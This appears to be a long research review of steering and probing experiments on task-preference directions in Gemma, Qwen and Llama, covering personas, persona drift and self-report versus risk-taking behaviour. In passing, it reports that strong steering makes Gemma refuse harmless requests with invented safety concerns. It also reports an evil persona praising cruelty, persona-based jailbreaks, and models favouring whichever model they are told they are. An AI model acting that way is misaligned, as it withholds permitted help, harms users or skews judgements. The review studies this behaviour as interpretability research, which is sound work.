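Gilg and colleagues' further claim that a descriptive probe should not respond to the edit is too strong, because "the person in this biography would enjoy this task" is also a description. A reader with no interest in TED talks could work it out from the same ten sentences. It might count as a preference if Gemma acts on it, so the case for an evaluative representation depends heavily on whether the vector affects choices.

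### Pushing two tasks in opposite directions

To test this, the researchers changed the activations at the tokens of the two tasks while Gemma read the choice prompt. With v as the preference vector scaled to length 1, and n as the average length of the activations at that layer, they set

h′ = h + c·n·v at the tokens of one task

h′ = h − c·n·v at the tokens of the other

The coefficient c ranged from −0.06 to 0.06, so steering shifted activations by at most 6 per cent of their typical length. On 150 pairs of tasks, balanced between harmful and harmless ones, the model's probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.01 at one end of this range to 0.99 at the other. Steering with random directions of the same size had no effect.

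The six per cent push is more than four times as large as the component that an activation with no special alignment would have along v. Real activations probably have a larger component than that, since v carries information about the task. Even so, the push could take them well outside the range that ordinary tasks produce.

The researchers also tried larger pushes, and set the limit of 6 per cent after inspecting the replies. At layer 25, a language model rated 95 to 100 per cent of replies as coherent with pushes of up to 5 per cent, and about 90 per cent with a push of 10 per cent. Choosing a range afterwards can make a result look stronger than it is. The choice probably affects the main result very little here, because the researchers based it on the quality of the replies, and because at layer 23, where steering works best, roughly one reply in ten contained no readable choice with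 or without steering.

Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect, changing the probability of choosing that task by about 0.50 between the largest subtraction and the largest addition. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector made Gemma avoid the steered task, but adding it left the probability near 0.5, which is what we'd expect without steering. When either task was harmful, adding and subtracting had effects of roughly equal size.

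Because of this asymmetry, when the researchers push two harmless tasks in opposite directions, Gemma may pick one only because they have made the other unattractive. The subtraction could account for nearly all of the main result, a swing from 0.01 to 0.99. If so, the swing would not be evidence that they can increase Gemma's preference for a harmless task.

One possible explanation is that the tasks used to build the scale included harmful requests, which sit at the bottom, so the vector may mostly reflect how acceptable a task is. A story and an algebra problem are both already acceptable, so there is little room to raise either, whereas a harmful request can move up or down. The direction also affects how readily Gemma refuses requests, which is consistent with this explanation. The cheese prompts are some evidence against it, because they changed the probe's scores among tasks that nobody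 would object to.

Another explanation is that the vector marks a task as the one to deal with next. A commenter on the post suggested that the probe might detect what is likely to appear in the answer, and asked whether the method would work just as well for a choice between two statements about Abraham Lincoln. The author replied that the probe learns from one task at a time, with no choice in the prompt. That answers the concern about the probe's predictions, but steering on a task's tokens during a choice could still draw attention to that task. Gilg and colleagues say they haven't ruled out every explanation based on a task's prominence in the prompt.

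Asking Gemma which task it would rather avoid could distinguish between these explanations. Adding the vector to the first task should make Gemma name the second task if the vector encodes preference, and the first if it encodes "pick this one".

### Why steering worked so much better than in the earlier post

The earlier post also reported steering in opposite directions on the two tasks, and its author called the effect modest. The same project later reported nearly complete control of the same model's choices.

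| | Earlier post | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer that supplied the vector | 31 | 23 |
| Token used to train the probe | Marker that opens the model's turn | Marker that closes the user's turn |
| Pairs of tasks | 300 with an uncertain choice | 150, balanced by harmfulness |
| Most effective push | 3% of activation length | 6% |
| Change in choices | About 17 percentage points | About 98 percentage points |

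The choice of layer is probably the main reason. The post used layer 31 because probes predicted utilities best there. For the later paper, Gilg and colleagues steered at 20 layers, each with the probe trained at that layer. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35, and they place the useful window at layers 17 to 26. Layer 31 is outside that window, and steering the task tokens there has much less effect.

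Their experiments with copied activations suggest why. In one version, they copied the activations at the end of the user's turn, one layer at a time, between prompts that listed the tasks in opposite orders. Up to layer 24, this almost never changed Gemma's choice. Between layers 28 and 34 it did so more than half the time, and at layer 35 the effect disappeared. Gemma seems to compute its choice from the task tokens by about layer 26, store the result at the end of the turn, and finish reading it from there by layer 35. If so, an edit to the task tokens at layer 31 would come too late to affect the choice.

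The researchers call this evidence tentative, and the effect is less reliable than their follow-up experiments suggest. Copying the activations at every layer at once flipped 56.9 per cent of 9,611 cases, while the 84 per cent rate came from a smaller follow-up built on 200 cases.

Other differences between the two studies matter less. Probes trained at either marker predict utilities almost equally well. A stronger push wouldn't have increased the post's effect, which peaked at 3 per cent, and replies lost coherence beyond 5 per cent. The post used pairs where Gemma's choice was uncertain, which should have made steering easier. But it measured uncertainty across both task orders combined, so some of those pairs were ones where Gemma always chose the task in the same position, and a weak push may not have been enough to change that.

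The window also makes it harder to speak of a single preference vector. From about layer 26 onwards, probes trained at different layers point in similar directions, and a probe trained at one layer works well at another. Probes from layers 2 to 17 point in directions almost unrelated to those of the late probes. Gilg and colleagues describe a single axis that stays stable across most of the network, but steering works best at layer 23, just before the stable layers begin. The vector that controls choices is related to the one that best predicts them, but it comes from a different layer and has different weights.

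### Effects on what Gemma says about a task

The post also reports a test of whether the vector changes stated preferences. Gemma rated 200 tasks one at a time, in three answer formats. Adding the vector to the task's tokens, the method that changed the model's choices, had no noticeable effect on its ratings. In two of the three formats, adding the vector at the marker that opens the model's turn moved the ratings from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good".

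There is some evidence that one direction influences both which tasks Gemma picks and how it rates them. But the researchers had to apply it in different places for each, and one answer format blocked the effect. If ratings and choices used the same signal in the same way, applying the direction to the task tokens should have changed both.

The post found no strong effect on answers to open-ended questions, such as how the model feels, although its sample was small. With the later method, Gilg and colleagues found a strong one. When Gemma rated its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10, steering moved its answer from 0 to 12, both of which are off the scale. Steering clearly changed how willing Gemma claimed to be, but the result looks more like an exaggerated answer than a change from one ordinary attitude to another.

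### True statements and the text encoder

Scores along the vector also differ between true and false claims. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma about 500 true and 500 false common-sense claims, each of which it had judged correctly three times out of three. The true claims scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a random true claim would outscore a random false one about 91 per cent of the time.

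The probe was not trained on true and false claims. The result could mean that the vector encodes a broad kind of approval, and the Assistant approves of accuracy as well as maths problems. It could also mean that the vector encodes something closer to agreement. A push towards "yes" on a task's tokens might well lead Gemma to pick that task without favouring it in any richer sense. The random-direction control can't rule out this second explanation.

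The text encoder makes the interpretation harder still. A probe on its output separated true claims from false ones about as well as the preference vector did, and at the end of the user's turn it was better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Gilg and colleagues accept that the encoder captures some evaluative structure of its own, partly because they trained its probe on utilities too.

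This means the encoder is a poor stand-in for pure description, so its good performance doesn't show that description is enough to predict Gemma's preferences. But an encoder never chooses a task, so its success means the worry about Mazeika and colleagues' probes also applies to the Gemma probe, which may detect how people write about good and bad things rather than what the model prefers. The clearest difference between the Gemma and encoder probes appears only when Gemma takes on another persona.

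### Other directions that predict preferences

Gilg and colleagues claim to have found a direction for preferences, but don't claim it is the only one. After removing it, they trained new probes, which still worked on familiar topics but failed on new ones. That failure is their main reason for treating the original direction as special. They repeated the removal several times, with each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones, and performance on familiar topics barely fell.

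The replacement directions do better on another test, though neither matches the original vector. Under about 20 prompts that changed Gemma's preferences, the original vector's scores had a median correlation of 0.58 with the new utilities, and the second direction reached 0.55. The third reached about 0.50 when the prompt gave Gemma new things to like, but only about 0.16 when it reversed Gemma's usual preferences.

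The second direction tracks changing preferences almost as well as the original, but it doesn't generalize to new topics. Either a direction can be evaluative within only some topics, or tracking a change in preference is easier than the researchers assumed when they designed the test. They conclude that the shifts in preference occupy at least two dimensions. That seems right, and it suggests that the original direction is the most general part of a larger structure.

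If several directions carry the same information, that may also explain why removing the vector hardly changes Gemma's choices, even at layer 23, where pushing along it has the greatest effect. An evaluative representation must, by definition, help to drive choices, and the steering result supports this much more strongly than the removal result does. With such redundancy, both results could occur even if Gemma ordinarily uses this direction. Removing the whole group of directions together would test this, but the researchers note that they haven't done so.

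### The missing effect on Qwen

On Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicts preferences better than it does on Gemma, but steering with it barely works. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers on ten pairs of tasks, and pushes of 5 per cent changed the probability of choosing the steered task by between −0.05 and 0.06. At layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, they also tried much larger pushes, up to twice the length of the activation. The effect stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 and did not increase steadily with the size of the push.

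Their explanation is that Qwen is a *mixture of experts*, a model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. They cite earlier work which found that steering along one direction had a weaker effect on such models, and that methods that accounted for the routing worked better. This is plausible, but they tested only one model of each kind, so they can't separate the effect of the design from that of size or training.

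The choice of layers is another possible explanation. Steering worked on Gemma between layers 17 and 26 of 62, or about 27 to 42 per cent of the way through the model. The six layers tested on Qwen were at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 per cent, all outside that range. The very large pushes were all at 79 per cent, where steering has no effect on Gemma either. The earlier post reported only a modest effect on Gemma after a similar choice, with the vector taken from the layer where prediction was best.

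The equivalent layers in Qwen would be about 13 to 20, though Qwen may not form its choices at the same relative depth as Gemma. Until someone steers those layers, the pilot can't show whether Qwen's choices are unresponsive to this direction or the researchers steered too late in the network. Ten pairs would give only a rough answer at any layer.

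## The same direction under different personas

One paragraph of instructions can change many of Gemma's preferences. By default, Gemma ranks requests for help with bribery and fraud near the bottom. When the prompt says it is Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake, it instead ranks tasks such as naming three types of renewable energy near the bottom. The preference vector comes from the default Assistant's choices, so it might represent only the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the vector still works when Gemma takes on another persona.

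### Predicting another persona's choices

The researchers measured Gemma's utilities under sixteen persona prompts to find personas with different tastes, and kept six: a mathematician who wants problems with definite answers, a slacker who wants short and easy tasks, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian who wants whatever most people would reject, an AI called Aura that claims to have an inner life, and Damien Kross, whom the paper calls the evil persona.

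The researchers then recorded Gemma's activations as it read tasks under each persona, and applied the Assistant-trained probe unchanged. The probe's predictions correlate with the evil persona's utilities at +0.243, while the Assistant's own utilities correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, it would give a request for a phishing email the same low score under every persona. Its predictions would then match another persona's choices about as well as the Assistant's utilities do, which for the evil persona is slightly worse than guessing.

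The probe's weights are the same for both personas, so the difference in scores must come from the activations. When Gemma takes on the evil persona, the tasks that persona prefers tend to score higher along a direction that the researchers fitted to the Assistant's choices. This suggests that Gemma represents the two personas' preferences partly in the same way.

Gilg and colleagues say that a probe which predicted only the Assistant's preferences could do no better than the correlation between the two sets of utilities. That isn't strictly true, because the probe makes errors, and the errors might happen to match the evil persona's tastes. If its scores never changed and correlated with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867, their highest possible correlation with the evil persona's utilities would be

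(0.867 × −0.146) + √((1 − 0.867²)(1 − 0.146²)) ≈ 0.37

But the probe could reach 0.243 this way only if its errors correlated at about 0.75 with the part of the evil persona's preferences that the Assistant's don't predict, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The researchers also trained a probe on each persona and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions correlated with the tested persona's utilities more strongly than the training persona's utilities did.

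Still, 0.243 is a weak correlation, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's utilities, compared with about 75 per cent for the Assistant's. Probes also remain biased towards the persona they were trained on. When the researchers applied a probe trained on one of the six personas to another, its predictions correlated on average at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona Gemma was playing and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on.

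Some personas' probes transfer much better than others. The contrarian's probe predicts other personas best, although it is the least accurate on its own persona. The slacker's probe is the most accurate on its own persona but predicts the others worst. The slacker cares mainly about effort, which may matter little to the other personas. Training a probe on several personas also improves transfer. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on an unseen persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. The mixture probably makes it harder for a probe to rely on one persona's favourite topics.

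### A score that changes sign

The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic. For each request, they supplied a reply that fulfilled it, as if Gemma had written it (a technique called *prefilling*), and applied the probe at the end of the reply. For comparison, they also scored the conversations with a text-encoder probe. The table gives the average score for the harmful versions minus the average for the harmless ones.

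| Probe | Assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

Under the evil persona, the Gemma probe scores harmful exchanges higher than harmless ones. The encoder probe still scores harmless exchanges higher, but the gap between the two shrinks by more than two thirds. A description of the conversation can therefore explain part of the change, but Gemma's activations contain something beyond that description. Aura's prompt narrows the Gemma probe's gap without reversing it, so a persona prompt alone isn't enough to cause the reversal.

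The gap cleanly reverses only on Gemma, at the end of a prefilled reply. It shrinks without changing sign on Qwen-3.5-122B at the end of the reply, and on both models at the end of the user's message. In another test, the encoder probe's scores for true and false statements also swapped places when a prompt told the model to lie. A change of sign therefore doesn't prove that a representation is evaluative, and the case for an evaluative representation depends on the encoder not reversing in this comparison.

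The reversal could also mean that the score measures how well a reply suits the speaker, since a harmful reply is out of character for the Assistant but in character for Damien Kross. That interpretation would explain why the effect is clearest after a reply.

### Steering six personas

If the personas share a mechanism for choosing, the Assistant's vector should also change what the other personas choose. Gilg and colleagues added it to one task and subtracted it from the other, as they had for the Assistant. Averaged over the six personas, the probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.05 to 0.95, and the change was at least 0.81 for every persona. This is much stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the predictions are, although it comes only from Gemma.

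Adding the vector to just one of two harmless tasks barely affects the Assistant's choice, but under the evil persona, Damien Kross, it raises the probability of choosing that task above 0.7. Damien Kross starts by disliking harmless tasks, so this difference fits the explanation that the Assistant has little room to rate them higher.

### Characters trained into the weights

All six personas depend on instructions in the prompt. To test whether the result holds without such instructions, the researchers used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had *fine-tuned* (trained further) to be sarcastic, poetic, loving and so on. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's utilities did. For one character, trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the ordinary model's utilities correlated with the character's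 at −0.14, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25. Both figures are close to those for Gemma's evil persona. The probe's figures are slightly inflated because the researchers used whichever of five layers worked best for each character.

In Qwen-3.5-122B, by contrast, probes did not transfer between personas. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,485 examples to produce a sadist, which chose the harmful task in 78 per cent of pairs and kept nearly all the model's ability at maths and general knowledge. A probe trained on one persona predicted that persona's preferences, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist. The correlation fell to −0.10 when the Assistant's probe was applied to the sadist, and to 0.05 in the reverse case.

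The researchers call this a clear negative result and suggest that fine-tuning may have created a partly separate set of preferences. Fine-tuning alone can't explain the result, since the probe transferred on Llama. They also suggest that a smaller model may have to fit different personas' preferences into a shared space, while a larger one can keep them separate. If so, a shared space may be less common in the models people use most.

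The −0.10 is hard to interpret because Gilg and colleagues don't report how the sadist's utilities correlate with the Assistant's, which was the comparison used on Gemma. If that correlation were −0.5, a score of −0.10 would still be much better than using the Assistant's utilities as the prediction. Even so, a probe whose scores correlate slightly negatively with another character's preferences would be useless for monitoring that character.

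### Preference or obedience

A sceptic could say that the vector measures obedience to the persona prompt. On this view, harmful tasks score highly under Damien Kross's prompt because they fit its instruction to be cruel, and pushing along the vector makes Gemma follow the prompt more closely.

On open-ended questions, adding the vector under the evil persona raised a rating of how evil the replies were from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant persona, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. At least part of the increase may come from Gemma accepting a role that it would otherwise reject. Gilg and colleagues say that these were questions about the self, with nothing to refuse. But in their own example, when Gemma is asked what makes a meaningful life, it refuses to play the evil character without steering. With steering, it plays the character, praises betrayal and describes enjoying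 screams.

The researchers' best reply to the obedience objection comes from steering against the prompt. When they add the vector to a harmless task and subtract it from a harmful one, the evil persona picks the harmless task, contrary to its instructions. If the vector only made Gemma more obedient, Gemma would be more likely to choose the harmful task, whichever task they added it to. This rules out a general increase in obedience, but the vector might still mark a task as the kind the prompt asks for. Adding it to a harmless task would then make Gemma treat that task as suitable for Damien Kross and choose it out of obedience.

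Moving the persona prompt to an earlier message made little difference. Steering still changed the probability of choosing a task from about 0.10 to 0.90, so the effect doesn't depend on the instruction being next to the tasks, though the instruction is still in the conversation. The results from the Llama characters are more convincing because those characters have no persona prompt. But they were trained to behave in character, so the probe could still be detecting what suits the character.

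Gilg and colleagues add that they trained the probe without a persona prompt, though they concede that this is a reason to doubt the objection rather than evidence against it. They also point out that strongly steering the Assistant in open-ended conversation makes Gemma disobedient at both extremes. At one, it invents safety concerns to refuse harmless requests, and at the other it turns down work as beneath it. The cheese and maths prompts described earlier are another reply to the objection.

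Together these replies answer the objection about literal obedience. They don't rule out that the vector encodes what suits the current character, but this may not be a rival explanation, because a character's preferences may be nothing more than what suits that character. Researchers could make progress by testing preferences that the prompt gives no reason to expect. If Gemma as Damien Kross reliably chose chess problems over crosswords, and the vector predicted this, the vector would be tracking more than the instructions.

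### Drifting away from the Assistant

A model can also change persona when nobody tells it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each model to answer questions in 275 roles, from evaluator to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. The largest source of variation separated roles that resemble the Assistant, such as consultant, from characters such as bards and ghosts. They then computed a direction that they call the Assistant Axis:

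a = mean(default Assistant replies) − mean(role-playing replies)

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally gave its own. When steered, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

Lu and colleagues looked for drift in ordinary use by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

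The process may be less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. A model may therefore be responding largely to the kind of message it has just received.

Lu and colleagues didn't measure utilities during these conversations, so they don't show that preferences change with position on the axis. But their results are a reason not to assume that a ranking obtained from isolated questions applies after an hour of emotional conversation. Their method of holding the persona in place could help to test this. For an axis a of length 1 and a chosen minimum τ, they replace each activation h with

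h′ = h − a · min(h·a − τ, 0)

The intervention raises any activation that falls short of τ in the Assistant direction to τ, and leaves the rest unchanged. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability. An experimenter could measure preferences late in a conversation, with and without the intervention, to see how much of any change comes from the persona.

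*Where is the Mind?* (2026), by Beckmann and Butlin, who also co-wrote the Gemma study, reports experiments that suggest how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. In a conversation where Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine", they shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies towards the Assistant persona without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the model always gave the ghost answer without this edit and always called itself a language model with it. So the persona depends partly on activations carried over from earlier replies.

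In another small test, they held Qwen to the Assistant end of the axis only while it was replying. This hardly changed its position on the axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading those messages. If preferences work similarly, this may be why the evil persona reverses Gemma's scores after a reply but not after a request. It can't be the whole explanation, because a prompt describing a compulsive liar reversed the scores of true and false statements even at the end of the user's message.

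### When a direction changes meaning

Comparing scores between personas assumes that the direction means the same thing under each. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check this assumption. The researchers used Gemma-3-27B to find a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to general yes-or-no questions. They included training examples in which a user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, to keep the direction from tracking whatever answer the model was expected to give.

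Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim it is conscious. The direction continued to separate right from wrong answers to basic science questions, but its scores reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the scores switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. A science fiction story about a conscious model had much less effect. The researchers think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and see no need to suppose that its underlying beliefs have changed.

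The same could be true of the preference vector. When its score for a harmful exchange rises under the evil persona, the vector might still represent "favourable to the current speaker", with only the speaker having changed, or it might now represent something else.

Steering helps to separate these possibilities. Lampinen and colleagues found a related direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" when the prompt contained only the question. The effect reversed after a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, but not after the conversation about consciousness. By contrast, Gilg and colleagues' vector made the steered task more attractive under all six personas. This is good evidence that the vector affects choices in the same way across personas, at least in short prompts. Neither study tests whether this effect would persist through a long conversation that gradually changes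 the model's role.

### Favouring whichever model it is told it is

In the experiments so far, personas change which tasks a model prefers. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked whether a model also favours itself, and what it counts as itself. They gave models a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "hate", and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, next to each word. On its public website, GPT-4o matched the positive words with GPT and the negative words with its rival at least 90 per cent of the time.

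The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, which doesn't tell the model which model it is. They then added one line to the prompt that gave the model either its true identity or that of the rival in the comparison.

| Identity given to GPT-4o | Favours GPT over Gemini | Favours GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 51% |
| ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| The rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

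The figures are the share of words assigned in GPT's favour, so 50 per cent means no preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. It favoured Claude when told it was Claude, but showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini when told it was GPT. Models also favoured an invented model called Kingo when told they were Kingo, so the effect doesn't require an existing reputation.

Lehr and colleagues argue that the models aren't just reacting to a name, because telling GPT-4o or Gemini "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model. They also argue against role-play, partly because telling Gemini to be neutral didn't change its bias. This argument is less convincing, because a model playing a character with a high opinion of itself might stay biased after being told to be fair, just as a biased person might. Whether or not the models are role-playing, a preference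 that reverses after one line of text is hard to attribute to GPT-4o independently of the identity it is given.

### Whose preference is it?

One view is that the preferences belong to the model, and personas are masks that hide or distort them. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* calls this the shoggoth view, after a monster from horror fiction, and contrasts it with the view that the model is more like an operating system that runs personas. If something behind the persona drives behaviour, training the persona to have good values may not be enough.

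Gilg and colleagues used their probes to test whether the Assistant's preferences persist beneath every persona. If they did, the predictions of probes trained on other personas should lean towards the Assistant's preferences. After accounting for the preferences of both the training persona and the persona being tested, what remained of the predictions most resembled the mathematician's preferences. The Assistant's came second, about level with Aura's and the strategist's. This is evidence against a hidden Assistant. It is weaker evidence against a hidden agent in general, since such an agent could have preferences unlike those of any persona in the set, or preferences that don't affect choices between these tasks.

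*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes a model's preferences to the character it is playing. On this account, a model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Someone talking to an AI assistant is therefore talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. This account fits the measurements well, since Gemma's choices form a separate, fairly orderly ranking under each persona, and no single ranking covers them all.

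Beckmann and Butlin ask what kind of thing such a character would be if it had a mind. They consider three candidates:

- The *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation. On this view, a conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura contains one mind whose character changes.
- The *instance-persona* is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so the same drift replaces one mind with another.
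- The *model-persona* is the set of mechanisms that produces a persona wherever it appears. Every conversation with Aura on a given model is then a conversation with the same mind.

The virtual instance is continuous across personas, because the activations stored under one persona remain available to the next, but its preferences may contradict each other within a single conversation. The persona views avoid this by treating a change of values as a switch to a different mind, but they have strange implications. An instance-persona would begin with access to another mind's plans, while a model-persona could believe opposite things in two simultaneous conversations, with no memory connecting them. The model-persona view also requires personas to form distinct regions in the activations rather than blend into each other, which Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge is still a hypothesis.

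The preference vector makes it hard to assign one set of task preferences to the whole model. Gemma seems to use the same mechanism to rank tasks under different personas, while the persona largely determines the ranking. A claim that Gemma likes maths is therefore incomplete without specifying which character was answering. The vector isn't evidence for one persona view over the other, since both predict that Gemma's evaluations will change with the character.

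The preferences may also belong to no one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting partner in a conversation is an illusion, because little except the transcript connects one step of the model's computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the transcript carries over. For instance, when a Claude model was asked to rhyme with "grab it", it represented the word "rabbit" before starting the line and used that plan while writing it.

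Finding the same direction under different personas is good evidence against the claim that only text persists, but continuity doesn't make a preference belong to anyone. A novelist who writes Damien Kross well has to keep track of what he wants, and may use the same skill for a kind character, even though there is no Damien Kross who wants anything. If Gemma were doing the same, we would expect to find shared machinery for preferences in it.

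## Separate directions for reporting and taking risks

If the same internal state produced both what a model says about itself and what it does, changing the model's activations in a way that affects one should also affect the other. In an early test on Gemma, the preference vector changed both the model's choices and its ratings of tasks, but the researchers had to apply it at different tokens for each. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026). They applied the same steering to four open models while the models answered questionnaires about themselves and while they chose how much to risk in gambling games, then compared the effects.

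Earlier studies found that models' answers about risk poorly predicted their choices. In a behavioural study by Kocielnik and colleagues, from the same group, models' stated intentions about a card game correlated with their play at only 0.22 within one conversation and 0.12 across separate ones. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between what models say and what they do for broader personality traits.

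At least three explanations fit this gap. A model may use different representations to describe itself and to choose. It may use the same representation for both but convert it into a rating and an action through different routes. Or the tests may cause the gap, because a questionnaire and a gambling prompt may be too different to put the model in comparable states.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gives evidence against one version of the third explanation, that self-reports fail to match behaviour because the questionnaires were written for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The models' answers still had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. But his questionnaire and behavioural samples came from different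 prompts, so the results don't rule out the broader version of the explanation. Steering lets researchers make the same change to the activations under both kinds of prompt.

### Two gambling games and two questionnaires

In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down. The model is given the number of loss cards, the points each gain card adds and the points a loss card takes away. A loss card also ends the round. The model says in advance how many cards it would turn over, and a higher number means more risk.

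In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds a little money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost. As in the card game, the model states a number in advance, here the number of pumps, but it isn't told the odds.

In both games, the researchers measure the probability that the model gives to each possible answer but do not play the game to the end, so these are enacted choices only in a limited sense. Valid answers received about 98 per cent of the probability in the card game but only about 4 per cent in the balloon game, because the models rarely began their reply with a bare number. The balloon results therefore cover only a small part of what the models might have said.

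One questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 statements such as "is talkative", which the model rates from 1 to 5. None of them is about risk. Kocielnik and colleagues combined the five trait scores using a profile from research on people, in which risk-takers are more extraverted and open, and less neurotic, agreeable and conscientious. On the other questionnaire, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, such as betting a day's income at the horse races.

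The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Where the directions came from

The researchers built directions by nine methods, which they grouped into four families according to the source of the contrast.

| Source | Methods | Risk-seeking side | Cautious side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | "Take maximum risks" | "Be extremely cautious" |
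| The model's own choices | 2 | Games where it tends to choose a high number | Games where it tends to choose a low number |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 3 | Someone who goes skydiving without hesitation | Someone who avoids dangerous sports |
| Personality descriptions | 2 | Someone outgoing, curious and careless | Someone reserved, conventional and organised |

Most of the directions are differences between mean activations. In one own-choice method, the researchers showed a model 32 card layouts, ranked them by the number of cards it was inclined to turn, and subtracted its mean activations on the lower half from those on the upper half. This method needs no text about risk, so the direction can't pick up the wording of such text.

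### Measuring the same push

With v as a direction of length 1, the researchers steered each model both ways:

h′ = h ± α·σ·v

The researchers did this at every token, in a band of middle layers. Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's activations along v, and the main experiments used α = 1. The researchers calculated σ separately for games and questionnaires, so "the same dose" means the same size relative to normal variation in each setting.

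They scored the card game by the log-odds of turning over more than half the deck. Suppose the probability of doing so is 0.30 with the push towards risk and 0.15 with the push towards caution. The difference in log-odds, which the researchers call the *swing*, is

ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.89

To judge whether 0.89 is large, they pushed the same model along eight random directions at the same dose. If the swings from those directions had a standard deviation of 0.1, the swing of 0.89 would be 8.9 *control SDs*. An effect counted as clearing the control only if it exceeded 3.5 control SDs in the intended direction.

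Dividing by the random-direction spread matters because some models react more strongly to any change in their activations. On the card game, the spread of swings was ten times as large for Qwen as for Ministral, and the division removed most of that difference. On DOSPERT, it made the models less comparable, so averages across models are least reliable there.

Each result combines 20 variations in the wording used to derive the direction, the layers steered, and the persona in the prompt, such as a makeup artist.

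### What each direction changed

Directions derived from trait descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not how they gambled. The five trait-based methods exceeded the control in 31 of 40 self-report cells and none of the 40 behavioural cells, where a cell is one combination of method, model and test. Directions derived from the models' own choices had a clear effect in all 16 behavioural cells but little effect on the questionnaires. Only task instructions regularly changed both, in 11 of 16 behavioural cells and 24 of 32 self-report cells.

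| Source of direction | Median effect on games | Median effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality descriptions | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The figures are in control SDs. The 42.1 is less impressive than it looks because the researchers took these directions from the point in the game where the model is about to give its number, then applied them to the same game. On the other game, the directions kept only 7 per cent of their effect. When the two pushes are compared, a direction built from card choices typically multiplied the odds of a high card number by about 2.3, but the odds of a high pump number by only about 1.1.

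These directions therefore don't represent a general willingness to take risks. Kocielnik and colleagues point out that people's scores on different risk games also correlate weakly. But the experiment found no attitude to risk in the models' behaviour that was common to both games, so it can only compare how a model describes itself with how it plays one particular game. The preference vector in Gemma, which also comes from choices, generalized to new topics much better.

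When the researchers raised the dose to eight times the main level, the average behavioural effect of the trait directions stayed within the range of random directions. This is evidence against the objection that the trait directions were too weak to affect behaviour. At twice the main dose, two directions meant to encourage risk made Qwen more cautious in the card game.

They also gave the models the original descriptions as a system prompt, which had a much larger effect than steering at the main dose. To compare the two methods, they calculated the share of each method's effect that fell on behaviour, where 0.5 means equal effects on the games and the questionnaires. The median share was 0.15 for trait descriptions in a prompt and 0.51 for task instructions. They conclude that trait descriptions change behaviour little even at full strength.

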